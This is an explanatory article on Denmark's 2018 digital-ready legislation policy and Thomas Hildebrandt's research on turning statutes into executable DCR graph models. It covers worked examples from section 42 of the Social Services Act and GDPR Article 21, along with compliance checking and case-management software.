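# Thomas Hildebrandt on digitalization-ready legislation and compliance by design in Denmark

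## What does Denmark require of new laws, and how does Hildebrandt's work bear on it?

Digitalization-ready legislation is law written so that authorities can administer it wholly or partly by digital means. It has been official policy in Denmark since 2018, and the government's English texts call it "digital-ready". Thomas Hildebrandt, a professor of computer science at the University of Copenhagen (not to be confused with the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt), works on the related problem of turning legal rules into models that a computer can run and check. His research aims at compliance by design, which means building legal requirements into a system before anyone uses it, instead of auditing the system afterwards. The policy concerns how ministries write laws, while his research concerns how public authorities later use software to handle cases under them.

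### The 2018 agreement

In January 2018 all the parties in the Folketing, the Danish parliament, agreed that new legislation should be clear enough to translate into digital solutions. Failed IT projects were part of the background, and the government's proposal from the year before, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Enkle regler mindre bureaukrati*, gave complex rules as one possible reason for such failures. Kristoffer Nilaus Olsen, who heads the secretariat that looks after the policy, uses public debt collection as the example in *Leveraging the process of legislative drafting as a stepping stone towards digital policymaking* (2024). The government wanted to replace the work of five separate bodies with one system that would deduct repayments from debtors' wages. Work began in 2005, with delivery planned for 2007, but the system did not arrive until 2013. Collection stopped in 2015 because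 errors had led to potentially unlawful administration, and in 2017 the government decided to scrap the system. Olsen attributes the failure partly to the law, which set different interest rates, time limits, fees and rights of appeal for different types of debt. The data on individual debts were also incomplete.

The new duty took effect on 1 July 2018. According to the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Guidance on digital-ready legislation*, the ministry behind a bill must assess its "public implementation impacts" and describe them in the explanatory notes, the commentary that goes to parliament with the bill. The assessment covers organisational and administrative effects, IT support and its risks, data protection, and the bill's fit with seven principles:

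1. Simple and clear rules, in consistent terms.
2. Digital communication with citizens and businesses, with an alternative for people who cannot use it.
3. The possibility of automated case processing, with objective criteria where they make sense.
4. Uniform concepts across authorities, and reuse of data that the authorities already hold.
5. Safe and secure data handling.
6. Use of existing public IT infrastructure, such as the national digital ID.
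7. Prevention of fraud and errors.

A ministry may depart from a principle, but it must give the reason in the notes, name the consideration it is protecting, and explain why it could not protect it while following the principles.

The third principle has the most far-reaching effect on the daily work of public offices. *Digitaliseringsklar lovgivning i Danmark* (Røhl, Plesner and Motzfeldt, 2025) illustrates it with a rule that uses the phrase "the greater part of the year", which a drafter should replace with "more than 250 calendar days a year". The original phrase leaves an official some discretion, meaning room to judge the individual case, while a computer can apply the new wording without help. The policy does not try to abolish discretion. *What is digital-ready legislation?*, from the Danish Agency for Digital Government, gives the best interests of the child as an example of a reason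 to set the principles aside. But even where a law needs professional judgement, the 2018 guidance encourages ministries to look for parts of the case handling that they could rewrite as objective rules.

The duty is therefore to assess and describe, which a ministry does in prose in the explanatory notes. The guidance suggests working methods, such as mapping the surrounding law or analysing administrative procedures, but these are optional. The duty does not require anyone to publish law as code, so it demands much less than the stronger versions of "rules as code", in which a government would issue an official machine-readable version of a law alongside the text.

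The requirement also has little force behind it. Røhl and colleagues point out that a bill that ignores the principles is still valid law once parliament passes it, and they know of no case in which a ministry was sanctioned for a poor assessment. The secretariat, which has had four or five full-time staff over the years, advises ministries but does not rule on whether a bill complies. Ministries should normally send it their drafts six weeks before public consultation, but by the agency's own count, cited in the study, only about one bill in ten arrived in time.

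### What the policy has achieved

According to Olsen, the secretariat had screened more than 1,200 draft bills by February 2024 and taken more than 500 of them into further consultation, and ministries had followed its recommendations in more than three quarters of cases. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's May 2025 review, *Afdækning af indsatsen for digitaliseringsklar lovgivning*, puts the rate at a stable level of about 80 per cent. The secretariat was then issuing just under 100 consultation responses a year and holding earlier, more thorough discussions on nearly 20 bills.

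These rates are weaker evidence than they seem. The secretariat calculates the 80 per cent figure itself, by comparing the draft it received with the bill that reached parliament, and includes recommendations that a ministry adopted only in part. A ministry can also accept a recommendation without the law becoming any easier to administer.

The advantage is clear in some cases. During the pandemic, parliament wanted to give 1,000 kroner to people on public benefits. The law made everyone eligible who had received such a benefit for April 2020, which the registers already showed, and the authorities paid 2.2 million people within eight days. Anyone the registers had missed could still apply.

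The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021) gives an earlier and fuller account. In the first two parliamentary sessions under the policy, the secretariat responded to 218 of 519 bills. Half of the senior officials interviewed thought that ministries had been able to follow the seven principles in new legislation to a large or very large extent. Three quarters said they had not managed to map a law's practical effects early in the political process, when the important choices are still open. Most of these percentages are multiples of a seventh or an eighth, which suggests seven or eight interviewees, so they give only a rough impression. In a separate survey of interest organisations and researchers, half thought the policy had contributed at least somewhat to digitalization that respects citizens' legal certainty, and a third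 thought it had contributed little or nothing.

The policy has had poor results with older laws. The parties agreed in 2018 that ministries should also keep existing legislation under review, but in 2021, 63 per cent of the officials said their ministry had made no systematic check of its existing laws. Four years later, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen found that no ministry was yet working systematically on the task. This also limits what the policy can do for new bills, because most of them amend an older act and inherit its structure. The 2025 review concludes that the effort as a whole is working well, but lists five areas for improvement: revision of existing law, better impact assessments, earlier attention to implementation, more attention to the groups a law affects, and more coherence across legislation.

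### The early pension

These figures all concern the drafting stage. Røhl and colleagues followed one law through to its administration. The early pension (*Tidlig Pension*), which the Social Democrats promised before the 2019 election, was to give people with very long working lives the right to retire up to three years before the state pension age. The policy should have been most likely to work here, because the party wanted objective criteria from the start, the political agreement called for digital applications and as much automation as possible, and the new government had staked its prestige on the result. The researchers read the agreement, the statute, the preparatory works and the administrative rules, and obtained further documents and correspondence from the authorities through access-to-information requests.

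The rules for counting years of work turned out to be complicated. For the years 1971 to 1977, an adult earned a full year by paying at least half of a full annual contribution to ATP, a compulsory labour-market pension. From 1978 the threshold was two thirds. Separate rules cover apprentices, the self-employed, parental leave, work abroad and much else, and an executive order adds another 64 sections. Applicants had trouble working out what they were entitled to, and apparently so did Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that pays the pension. In a 2023 ruling on five complaints, the national appeals board corrected the authority's reading of the rules in all five.

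Obtaining the data was a second obstacle. Far more applicants than expected needed old records from the National Archives, where searches required manual work and staff had no legal power to put pension applicants first in the queue. Parliament had to pass an amendment in November 2021, with 12.1 million kroner for the archives.

Earnings on top of the pension reduce the payment, so the law has to fix which month a wage belongs to. ATP, which runs the administration, asked for the month of taxation, which always appears in the national income register. The ministry agreed in its reply to the consultation, but nobody corrected the explanatory notes, which referred to the month the wage "relates to". Officials later concluded that they could not disregard the notes, so Udbetaling Danmark can automate the payments only provisionally, by making an assumption about the month.

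Haste explains some of this. The public consultation ran for two weeks in November 2020, and the government introduced the bill on the day it closed. But the authors also see a weakness in the policy itself, because rules cannot be both simple and objective if the reality they apply to is not simple. One case cannot show how often this happens, and few benefits depend on payroll records from the 1970s. The authors grant that the need for such data was specific to this law, though they expect similar difficulties elsewhere. Their point about the principles still seems right. The official list presents simple rules and objective criteria as if they supported each other, but the effort to be objective about very different working lives made this law so long.

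### Hildebrandt, EcoKnow and DCR Solutions

One response to a law like that is to simplify it. Hildebrandt's research takes a different route, which is to accept the text with its exceptions and give caseworkers software that keeps track of it. (A caseworker is a public employee who handles a citizen's case and prepares or takes the decision.)

Hildebrandt started in theoretical computer science. Dansk IT's speaker biography *Thomas Hildebrandt* lists a PhD from Aarhus University and a background in formal semantics and mathematical models of processes, which describe exactly what a process may do at each point. From 2011 to 2018 Hildebrandt was an associate professor at the IT University of Copenhagen and headed a research group there on process modelling. The work led to DCR graphs (Dynamic Condition Response graphs), which describe a process as events and the rules between them, in a form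 a computer can execute.

The main attempt to bring this into public administration was EcoKnow, a research project on digital support for case work that Hildebrandt led. Kickbusch (2021) reports in *Digitalt værktøj guider sagsbehandlere gennem den evigt foranderlige lovjungle* that Innovation Fund Denmark put 16 million kroner into the project in 2017 and that it finished in 2021. The original partners were the IT University, the University of Copenhagen and the Technical University of Denmark; the municipalities of Copenhagen and Syddjurs; the Danish Association of Social Workers; Kammeradvokaten, the legal adviser to the Danish state; and the companies KMD, Exformatics, Globeteam and the Italian firm MAPS. Infoventure and Fujitsu joined later.

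During the EcoKnow project, one of the partners set up DCR Solutions to keep the tool in use after the funding ended. The company replaced Exformatics in the partnership. Ingeniøren's *Thomas Hildebrandt* dates its founding to 2018, and Hildebrandt sat on its board from then until 2021. Its technology is now part of KMD WorkZone, an information system that many public bodies use. The board seat gave Hildebrandt a commercial interest in the method during most of EcoKnow, which bears on how much weight to give his public statements from those years.

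### Auditing afterwards, or building the law in

*Digital experiences in creating digital services* (López 2020) gives the clearest description of the problem the group starts from. Hugo-Andrés López, a colleague of Hildebrandt's who was also affiliated with DCR Solutions, wrote it alone. He writes that authorities usually check legal compliance only after developers have released a first version of a system, when auditors examine whether it respects the rights in the law. This is expensive because it is hard to find the code that corresponds to a given right, and because nobody knows in advance which parts of the system a rule change will affect. If the audit fails, developers have to rebuild parts of the system. Under compliance by design, the legal analysis comes before the system, in a form that lets a computer do the checking. López argues that one can then trace the effect of an amendment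 without programming a new solution.

The argument depends on how often the law changes, and social services law changes often. The Consolidation Act on Social Services, which governs support for families and the placement of children in care, among other things, had 198 articles. The think tank Justitia, whose report López cites, counted 725 changes to it between 1 January 2007 and 1 July 2019. That is more than one a week on average, and some sections changed as many as 13 times in one year.

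López also reports that Danish municipalities each handled an average of about 9,337 cases under the act in the three years before the paper. In the first half of 2018, 9.5 per cent of cases came up for revision, for instance on appeal, and 5.1 per cent of decisions had to be reversed. Errors, or at least disagreements, are therefore common enough to matter. These figures support compliance by design less strongly than those on legal change, because López does not give the causes. Software can catch a missed deadline or a hearing that was never held, but it can do much less when an appeals body weighs a family's circumstances differently.

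In *New technology to prevent future IT flops in the public sector*, a 2019 University of Copenhagen news item, Hildebrandt complains that money was spent on "great big fancy maps of organizational workflows" that did not work in practice, and proposes starting instead from the rules an authority must follow. The software then gives caseworkers a checklist of what remains before they can close a case, lets them do the work in any order the rules allow, and lets the organisation change a rule when the law changes. The article names DCR Solutions as a collaborator but does not mention the board seat. In an interview the same year, Aktuel Naturvidenskab's *En verden uden Amanda*, Hildebrandt would not promise that the technology would prevent failed projects. Two years later, Hildebrandt told Kickbusch that the tool reminds caseworkers of steps such as meeting the child or the parents, but never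 decides whether to remove the child from home.

None of this is a comment on the 2018 requirement, and Hildebrandt has made no known statement about it in talks, university news or the trade press. *Borgernær og inkluderende digitalisering i Danmark*, a joint paper by de Boer, Nino and colleagues, comes closest. Hildebrandt and more than thirty others signed it, and it was sent to parliament's digitalisation committee in the 2022–23 session. It proposes eight principles for citizen-centred digitalization, the first being that digitalization must always support citizens' rights, but it does not discuss the requirement either. The connection between the policy and the research therefore has to be inferred from their content.

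On that basis, the requirement and Hildebrandt's work complement each other fairly well. The requirement applies to new bills, while EcoKnow worked with the Social Services Act, an older law with many amendments and a good deal of discretion, much of it about children. Municipalities still have to administer the act, even though ministries have been slowest to revise laws of that age and the agency itself gives the interests of the child as an example of a reason to depart from the principles.

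In its 2018 guidance, the Danish Agency for Digital Government asks whether a law with process requirements lists the individual steps in the order of the workflow. Hildebrandt's approach differs in that it leaves the order open unless a rule fixes it. A statute can list steps in their usual order without making that order binding, but the text will not always make clear whether the order is binding, so anyone who turns it into a model has to decide.

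## How is a paragraph of law turned into a model that a computer can run?

Section 42 of the Danish Act on Social Services is short enough to trace from statute to model. It requires the municipality to pay compensation for lost earnings to a person who maintains a child under 18 at home, if the child has a substantial and permanent physical or mental impairment, or a serious, chronic or long-term illness. Care at home must be a necessary consequence of the impairment, and it must be "most expedient" for the mother or father to provide it. A second subsection waives the home-care requirement for certain children in hospital, if the impairment makes the parent's presence there necessary and that presence is most expedient for the child.

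López uses this provision to show what a DCR graph of a law looks like. The rule has since moved to section 87 of the Child's Act, which took effect on 1 January 2024. Its substance is the same, according to *juridisk serviceeftersyn om personkredsen for tabt arbejdsfortjeneste*, a 2025 review by the national appeals board, Ankestyrelsen, of how six municipalities decide which children the rule covers.

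### Events, markings and relations

The events of a DCR graph are the things that can happen in a case, such as a parent documenting an illness or a municipality paying a benefit. Each event usually has a role, which fixes who may carry it out. The state of the case at any moment is the marking. For every event it records whether the event has happened, whether it is included (currently relevant) and whether it is pending (still owed). In the version with time that López, Debois and colleagues (2020) use in *Business Process Compliance using Reference Models of Law*, a paper Hildebrandt co-wrote, the marking M gives each event e three values:

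M(e) = (h, i, p)

Here h is either "false" or the number of time units since e last happened, and i is true or false. The value p is "false" if e is not required, a number if e has a deadline, and ω if e must happen eventually but has no deadline.

Relations between events determine how the marking can change. *Declarative Event-Based Workflow as Distributed Dynamic Condition Response Graphs* (Hildebrandt and Mukkamala, 2011) defines four relations, and later versions of the graphs add the milestone.

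| Relation from A to B | Effect | Legal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | B cannot happen until A has happened, if necessary a minimum time ago | A requirement that limits a permission |
| Response | When A happens, B becomes pending, with or without a deadline | A duty |
| Exclusion | When A happens, B drops out: it cannot happen, and it no longer blocks or obliges anyone | An exception |
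| Inclusion | When A happens, B becomes relevant, or relevant again | A rule for special circumstances |
| Milestone | B cannot happen while A is pending | A step that must wait until someone has met a duty |

An event is enabled, meaning it may happen now, if it is included, all its included conditions have happened and none of its included milestones is pending. When it happens, the software records it, clears its pending flag and applies its effects on other events. A case is complete when no included event is pending. The model needs no separate relation to grant permission, because any event that no relation blocks is allowed.

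In the formal semantics, time cannot pass a deadline while the required event has not yet happened, so no run of the model contains a late step. Real caseworkers can be late, so López also suggests using the models to monitor cases in progress.

A flowchart shows which step follows which and rules out anything its designer did not draw. A DCR graph states only what the law forbids or requires and leaves the rest open. In *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026), Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, including Hildebrandt and López, consider this approach closer to the nature of law. In a home-care case under section 42, for example, four facts must be established before payment, but the statute does not say in which order. A caseworker using the graph can establish them in any of 24 orders, or go back to one of them. A flowchart could offer the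 same freedom if its designer marked the steps as parallel, but a designer who draws only the usual sequence makes that sequence compulsory.

This freedom concerns the order of the work. The discretion in section 42 lies mostly in the words "most expedient". The graph has a single event for that judgement, which records that the municipality has reached a conclusion. The reasoning is left to the caseworker. The notation also does not guarantee flexibility. Municipal users told López and colleagues that official guidelines often have to supplement a general law, and that guidelines written as step-by-step instructions can produce a model with too many constraints.

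### Running a case under section 42

López's graph has nine events. Five belong to the parent:

- *household*: the parent maintains a child under 18 at home
- *impairment*: the parent documents that the child's function is substantially impaired
- *illness*: the parent documents a serious, chronic or long-term illness
- *home care*: the parent documents that the child receives care at home
- *hospital care*: the parent shows that the child receives care in hospital

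The other four belong to the municipal council:

- *best carer*: it is most expedient that the mother or father cares for the child
- *hospital presence*: the mother or father is present at the hospital
- *presence best*: that presence is most expedient for the child
- *payment*: the council pays the compensation

He explains the main relations in prose. Documenting the impairment creates a duty to pay. Home care and hospital care exclude each other, and hospital care adds facts that the council must document. Payment can be made only when each of its conditions has either been met or no longer applies.

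The prose does not list those conditions individually, but they are in the statute. Conditions in a DCR graph are cumulative, while the statute requires only impairment *or* illness, so documenting one has to exclude the other. Otherwise the parent would need to prove both. A reconstruction on this basis gives the following run for a child with an impairment who is cared for at home.

| Step | Happened | Excluded | Pending | Still blocking payment |
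|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | hospital presence, presence best | nothing | household, impairment, illness, home care, hospital care, best carer |
| 1. Parent shows household | household | hospital presence, presence best | nothing | impairment, illness, home care, hospital care, best carer |
| 2. Parent documents impairment | household, impairment | hospital presence, presence best, illness | payment | home care, hospital care, best carer |
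| 3. Parent documents home care | household, impairment, home care | hospital presence, presence best, illness, hospital care | payment | best carer |
| 4. Council documents best carer | household, impairment, home care, best carer | hospital presence, presence best, illness, hospital care | payment | nothing |
| 5. Council pays | all of these and payment | hospital presence, presence best, illness, hospital care | nothing | nothing |

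The council owes the payment from step 2 but may not make it until step 4 is done. After step 5, nothing is pending and the caseworker can close the case.

If the parent had shown hospital care at step 3 instead, "home care" would no longer have been a condition, and "hospital presence" and "presence best" would have become conditions. This matches the second subsection, which removes only the home-care requirement and adds two others.

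The event labels, however, omit parts of the statute. The impairment label leaves out the word "permanently", and the labels for home care and hospital presence leave out the requirement that the impairment make the care or presence necessary. A caseworker who relied on the checklist alone could tick every box without considering whether the impairment meets these conditions.

### When the child is not cared for at home

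Now suppose that the parent documents the household and the impairment, but a day centre looks after the child and the child is not in hospital. The case stops after step 2. Payment is pending, so the model shows it as owed. It is blocked, however, because neither home care nor hospital care has happened or dropped out.

Under the legal text, however, compensation is subject to the condition that the child receives care at home, so the municipality owes the parent nothing if that condition fails. The graph prevents a wrongful payment, but it records a duty that never arose in law. Because none of the nine events is a refusal, the caseworker cannot clear that duty and close the case.

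The mismatch comes from the response from impairment to payment, which López states explicitly, so it does not depend on how one reconstructs the conditions. One could defend the model by reading "pending" more loosely, as something the case still has to settle. Adding a decision to the model would be a better repair. Documenting the impairment would then create a duty to decide, a favourable decision would create the duty to pay, and a refusal would exclude payment. The example is an illustration in an academic article, not a system in use, but it shows how easily a single arrow can change the meaning of a provision, which in a live system would affect applicants.

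### Marking up the text

The main tool for getting from the statute to the graph is the Process Highlighter. López, Debois and colleagues, including Hildebrandt, present it in *The Process Highlighter* (2018). The user highlights words in a document and labels them as a role, an event or a relation. In the sentence "Payout requires pre-approval by the line manager", for example, the user marks "payout" and "pre-approval" as events and the requirement as a condition between them. The tool then draws the corresponding part of the graph.

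The tool links the words to the graph in both directions, so a change to the graph can alter the marks in the text. It shows elements in red if they have no source in the text, and the user can then link them to a passage or add the missing point to the description. These links are the basis of traceability, the ability to go from a step in a system to the legal text that justifies it, and back.

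A few employees of Syddjurs municipality, with backgrounds in law and social work and earlier training in DCR graphs, used the tool to model the municipality's own guidelines on section 42. They found it effective and easy to use. But they had trouble with some of the criteria that make an assessment of a child's needs lawful, because these are hard to represent as activities that someone carries out. López and colleagues point out that the same difficulty would arise with pen and paper, which means that better software cannot remove it.

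In a later user study, *Exploring the Modeling of Declarative Processes Using a Hybrid Approach*, Abbad Andaloussi, Buch-Lorentsen and colleagues asked seven Syddjurs employees and ten students to model a description of how to write a project proposal. They recorded what the participants did on screen and interviewed them afterwards. Most participants first used the highlighter for events and roles, then moved to the drawing tool and added most of the relations by hand. Some said they could see the connections better in a diagram, and others could not find the exact words in the text that expressed a constraint.

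The sample was small and the text was not a law, so the study can only suggest where the difficulty lies. The pattern makes sense, though, because statutes usually name the people and the actions but are often unclear about whether the actions must happen in a set order. The modeller therefore does most of the interpretation when drawing the arrows, and an arrow drawn by hand has no link to the text unless the modeller adds one. This makes the arrows the hardest part of the model to trace back to the text, although they are the part a later reader most needs to trace.

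### Testing the model

López describes two kinds of check that a model should pass before anyone uses it to judge a real work process. The first is simulation. Caseworkers turn existing cases, including precedents, into scenarios, some that the model should permit and some that it should not. They run each scenario through the model one event at a time and look at the marking. A model of a law should at least reproduce earlier decisions. López and colleagues compare this method to test-driven development in programming, where the programmer writes down the expected result before writing the code.

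The second check searches for logical errors automatically. A deadlock is a state in which something is pending but no event is enabled, as when everyone is waiting for someone else. In a livelock, people can keep working but never reach the required step. A program can search for both because a finite DCR graph without time has a finite number of states. According to Chalkidis and colleagues, this also holds for graphs with time if the deadlines and delays are bounded.

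The two checks find different mistakes. In the day-centre case, a deadlock search would report nothing, because the home-care event is still enabled and the program has no information that it will never be true. A lawyer who wrote a test case would notice the problem at once, because the case should close without payment and the model has no run in which that happens. Another useful test case is a child who goes into hospital after a period at home. Documenting home care excludes hospital care, so the caseworker could not record the admission unless another relation includes hospital care again.

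### The GDPR trial

In 2017 the group tried the method on a much larger text, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was to apply from May 2018. *Digitalising the General Data Protection Regulation with Dynamic Condition Response Graphs* (Heuck, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2017) lists 19 fragments the group modelled, from giving consent to reporting a data breach within 72 hours. They based the fragments on guidance from the ICO, the British data protection authority, so the ICO had already done part of the interpreting.

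The consent fragment is an example of a milestone. "Give consent" starts as pending and blocks "record personal data" until the person agrees. If the person refuses, the model excludes the whole group of events. If they agree, they can later withdraw, and the organisation must then delete or anonymise any data it has recorded. "Pending" here means only that the organisation is waiting for an answer, because nobody has a duty to consent under the GDPR.

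The researchers showed the result to a GDPR compliance consultant who already knew DCR graphs. The consultant thought it helped make the interpretation precise, but that the notation took training to understand and use. The researchers also merged the fragments by hand with the grant process at Dreyers Fond, a foundation that supports architects and lawyers, and simulated the combined process with a caseworker. She discovered tasks that would be new to her, such as handling a withdrawal of consent. This was a proof of concept with one consultant and one caseworker, and two of the researchers worked for Exformatics, which supplied the foundation's case management system.

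Readability remains a problem. Staff who later worked with models of Danish and Italian law told López and colleagues that they could understand the models after some training but struggled with the large ones. The biggest model of a single article had 86 events and 125 relations, while Chalkidis and colleagues estimate that people can comfortably follow at most 20 to 30 events. Even a simple sequence or an exclusive choice needs several arrows. *Improving the Understandability of Conceptual Models via Abstract Notation Engineering* (Abbad-Andaloussi, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces nine symbols for common patterns. Participants rated the symbols they tested as clearer than the standard notation and preferred them.

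Cross-references make the models larger. According to López, evaluating Article 32 of the GDPR, on the security of processing, also requires considering three other articles, one of which has ten dependencies of its own. The 2020 framework avoids this problem by covering only self-contained procedural provisions.

### Data, decisions and language models

The section 42 graph contains no data. The parent states whether the child is under 18, although a computer could work this out from a date of birth. Later versions of the notation can store values, make relations depend on them and perform calculations.

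Chalkidis and colleagues illustrate this with two passages from the 21-page Danish guideline on supplementary grants for students with disabilities. When the case manager asks for more medical information, setting a deadline becomes pending. The case manager enters a date, which the graph stores. The applicant's reply then becomes pending, as does a "deadline expired" event that the software executes automatically on that date. If the applicant replies or asks for an extension in time, the expiry event is cancelled. If the applicant asks for an extension, the case manager must set a deadline again but may keep the same date. If the deadline passes, the applicant can no longer send the information or ask for more time, and the agency decides based on the information it has, which often means a rejection. The guideline mentions this on page 14, where an applicant could easily miss it.

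The same paper describes a chatbot in which a language model interprets citizens' messages and the DCR graph determines which questions to ask and what conclusion follows. In a test with an old Covid-19 guideline, the language model read "No way, it is my neighbor" as a "no" to the question of whether the person lived with someone infected. The rules cannot detect a misreading if the answer has the right format, so the chatbot shows its interpretation and lets the user correct it.

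Using language technology to draft the graph itself is harder. Most of the 46 studies that López and Hildebrandt (2024) review in *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance*, all published by September 2017, relied on manual work to extract the rules. For long documents, López, Marquard and colleagues (2019), in *Assisted Declarative Process Creation from Natural Language Descriptions*, extended the highlighter with software that used grammatical patterns to suggest roles, events and relations. The user accepted or rejected each suggestion.

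Chalkidis and colleagues write that the current tools rely on early language models, capture only the most basic elements of a graph and ignore data. The developers also trained them on descriptions of business processes, not on legal texts. The group plans to use modern language models for the task, with a person checking the result. The paper cites two 2025 studies that López co-wrote, one on extracting declarative processes from text with large language models and one on detecting ambiguity in process descriptions, but gives no accuracy figures for drafting.

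Researchers outside the group have measured how well models label the parts of a legal sentence, a narrower task that is closer to marking roles and events than to drawing the arrows between them. *Semantic role extraction in law texts* (2025) reports an accuracy of about 0.88 for models trained specifically on annotated legal text, compared with at most about 0.6 for general language models that were only prompted. General models have improved greatly since then, so the second figure is probably out of date.

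## How can one show that a system follows the law?

Even a well-tested model of a statute shows only how somebody has read it. The organisation that applies the statute has its own procedure, with its own terms and many steps that the law doesn't mention. To compare this procedure with the law, López and colleagues use two separate DCR graphs in their 2020 framework. The reference model represents only a legal provision, and the other graph represents the organisation's process. A term alignment then maps each event in the law to the corresponding activity in the process.

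A compliance officer with a legal background writes the reference model, and may need to consult national implementing acts to determine what an abstract phrase covers. The process model comes from interviews with people who know the work, or from software that reconstructs it from records of past cases. Because the models are separate, several municipalities can organise the same benefit differently and still check their processes against one shared reference model of the law.

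### The right to object on a building site

The worked example in the 2020 paper starts from Article 21(1) of the GDPR. A person may object "at any time", on grounds relating to their particular situation, to the processing of their personal data. The organisation must then stop, unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. The reference model has three events:

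- B1: process personal data
- B2: object
- B3: stop processing

It has two relations. B1 is a condition for B2, so nobody can object before processing has begun. B3 is a response to B2, so an objection creates a duty to stop.

The process comes from the construction industry, and the researchers drew on interviews with specialists and a workshop to model it. A subcontractor who discovers work that the contract did not cover submits a change request with documentation. A trade package manager checks the request and can reject it, ask for more documents, or accept it and send it to the project manager, who makes the final decision. The subcontractor can cancel at any point after submission, and the request is then deleted. The alignment uses three of the 17 activities in this process.

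| Event in the law | Activity in the process |
|---|---|
| B1: process personal data | A2: submit change request |
| B2: object | A3: cancel request |
| B3: stop processing | A17: delete request |

Under the resulting rule, a subcontractor who has submitted a request may cancel it, and the project manager must eventually delete a cancelled request. The formal version also makes cancellation a condition for deletion, which neither the reference model nor Article 21 does. A firm that deleted old requests on its own initiative would therefore break this rule while still complying with the article.

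### Compliance as refinement

The formal definition compares runs. A run is a sequence of events that the graph permits, and it counts as acceptable if every pending event eventually happens or drops out. Write lang(P) for the acceptable runs of the process P, lang(L) for those of the legal rule L, and alph(L) for the events in the rule, renamed according to the alignment. P is a refinement of L if

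lang(P)|alph(L) ⊆ lang(L)

The vertical bar means that one keeps only the events that the law mentions. After the other events are removed from any acceptable run of the process, what remains must be a run that the law allows. If a subcontractor documents the extra work, submits the request and cancels it, and the project manager then deletes it, the remainder is "submit, cancel, delete", which the rule allows. Without the deletion, the remainder would be "submit, cancel", which leaves a duty unmet.

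For the compliance test itself, López and colleagues use a variant. They first merge the two graphs, so that the relations of both apply, and then ask whether the merged graph refines the rule:

lang(L ⊕ P)|alph(L) ⊆ lang(L)

A process with no relation between cancellation and deletion would pass this test, because the merger adds the missing duty. Passing shows that the process does not undermine the law's rules when both apply together, but it guarantees compliant cases only if the organisation then runs the merged graph. An auditor of an existing system would need to apply the first formula to the process as it stands.

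The construction process satisfied two of the three rules. One was the Article 21 rule, and the other was based on the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which the GDPR has since replaced. This second rule requires the trade package manager to notify the subcontractor "eventually" that processing has begun, whereas the directive requires the notice at the time of recording. The process failed the third rule, which was the organisation's own target rather than a law, that a change request should be valid for 60 working days and then close.

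That third rule had two alignments, since a request can end with either an amended contract or reasons for a rejection. López and colleagues call a process strongly compliant if it passes under every alignment and weakly compliant if it passes under at least one. They do not explain why the process failed this rule.

### What such a proof is worth

The Article 21 model omits everything after the word "unless", which makes it stricter than the law on this point. A firm that keeps a request because it needs the document in a lawsuit acts lawfully, but the model treats the missing deletion as a violation. The error favours the person who objects, though it could also lead a firm to destroy evidence it had a right to keep. A modeller could add an event for demonstrating overriding grounds, which would exclude the duty to stop, but someone would still have to judge whether the grounds were compelling.

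The paper's quotation from the GDPR article also leaves out that this right to object applies only where the organisation processes the data for a public task or for legitimate interests. If a firm processes the data because a contract with the person requires it, the right may not apply, and a lawyer has to settle that before the model is useful.

The model is too lenient in other respects. Under the article, the organisation shall "no longer process" the data after an objection, but the graph still allows B1, so "process, object, stop, process" is an acceptable run. An exclusion from B2 to B1 would repair this. The alignment also equates processing with submitting the request, although the managers who check and forward a request with the subcontractor's name on it are processing personal data too. The formal definitions match each event in the law to exactly one activity, so they cannot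 represent this directly.

Refinement also has a weakness when the law grants a right. It limits what a process may do, but it does not require the process to keep any option open. Suppose the firm made subcontractors wait 60 days before they could cancel. Every run the process still allowed would fit the model, so the process would pass, even though Article 21 grants the right to cancel at any time. A process in which nobody could ever cancel would also pass. The framework also includes test scenarios and checks on whether a given event can be reached, which could catch the problem if somebody thought to test for the right.

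The check can therefore establish that no permitted sequence of steps breaks the rule only if the reference model states the law correctly and the alignment picks the right activities. This is still useful because people are bad at working through all the possible sequences in a process with 17 activities. But in the Article 21 example, the reference model and the alignment contain more errors than a computer is likely to find by checking the sequences, so a lawyer's time is best spent on those two inputs.

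### How hard the check is

A computer can always reach an answer, because a graph of this kind has finitely many relevant states and there are finitely many alignments to try, but it may take too long. Checking refinement is NP-hard even for graphs without deadlines, so no known method is fast in every case, and the time needed can grow very quickly with the size of the model.

As a shortcut, López and colleagues check whether a process is non-invasive, meaning that it contains no inclusion or exclusion that points to one of the law's events. A non-invasive process always passes the merged test, and a program can check for this property in polynomial time, essentially by reading through the list of relations. Extra conditions, duties and milestones can only remove runs, so they cannot make a forbidden run acceptable. Exclusions and inclusions can, because an exclusion may cancel a duty or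 lift a condition that the law imposed, and an inclusion may bring back an event that the law had excluded.

Passing the shortcut shows that a process complies, but a process that fails it may still comply, and only the slow check can then determine whether it does. The paper advises modellers to avoid unnecessary inclusions and exclusions on events that the law may govern. This is sensible, but DCR graphs also use exclusion to express exceptions, and an organisation that closes a case early will often want to exclude the remaining tasks.

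The results cover the order of events and their deadlines, but not data, resources or dependencies between laws. López and colleagues note that the proof of decidability fails once a graph contains sub-processes. The 2020 paper's proofs therefore do not cover the student grant model described earlier, in which the case manager enters a date that the graph uses as a deadline.

### From the caseworker's screen to the provision

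A caseworker's connection to the law begins with a list of tasks. *Declarative Process Models in Government Centric Case and Document Management* (Nørgaard, Andreasen and colleagues, 2017) explains how KMD WorkZone produces that list. When a case opens, WorkZone queries the DCR engine for enabled or pending events and displays them. When the caseworker completes a task, WorkZone reports the event to the engine and gets a new list.

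KMD demonstrates this with applications for a permit to fly a foreign flag in Denmark. The software checks the application against a list of words that might indicate a problem, confirms that there is a phone number, records the permit as granted and sends the letter. In one case, the first activity ran at 11:36:19 and the letter went out at 11:40:33. Most of that time was spent waiting for the system to index the application. Another applicant had used the word "boots", which was on the list, so the automatic processing stopped and a single task called "Determine outcome manually" appeared. The caseworker could open the task to read instructions. Afterwards, the history showed every activity with its time.

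This connects the task to the event. Connecting the event to the provision depends on the links that the Process Highlighter creates between a graph and the legal text. But those links are part of the modelling tool, and WorkZone can run a case without them. KMD's developers needed only each event's identifier, description and role. Unless the modeller writes the legal reference into the instructions, a caseworker may have to leave the case system to find it. The flag demonstration shows instructions and times but no provision.

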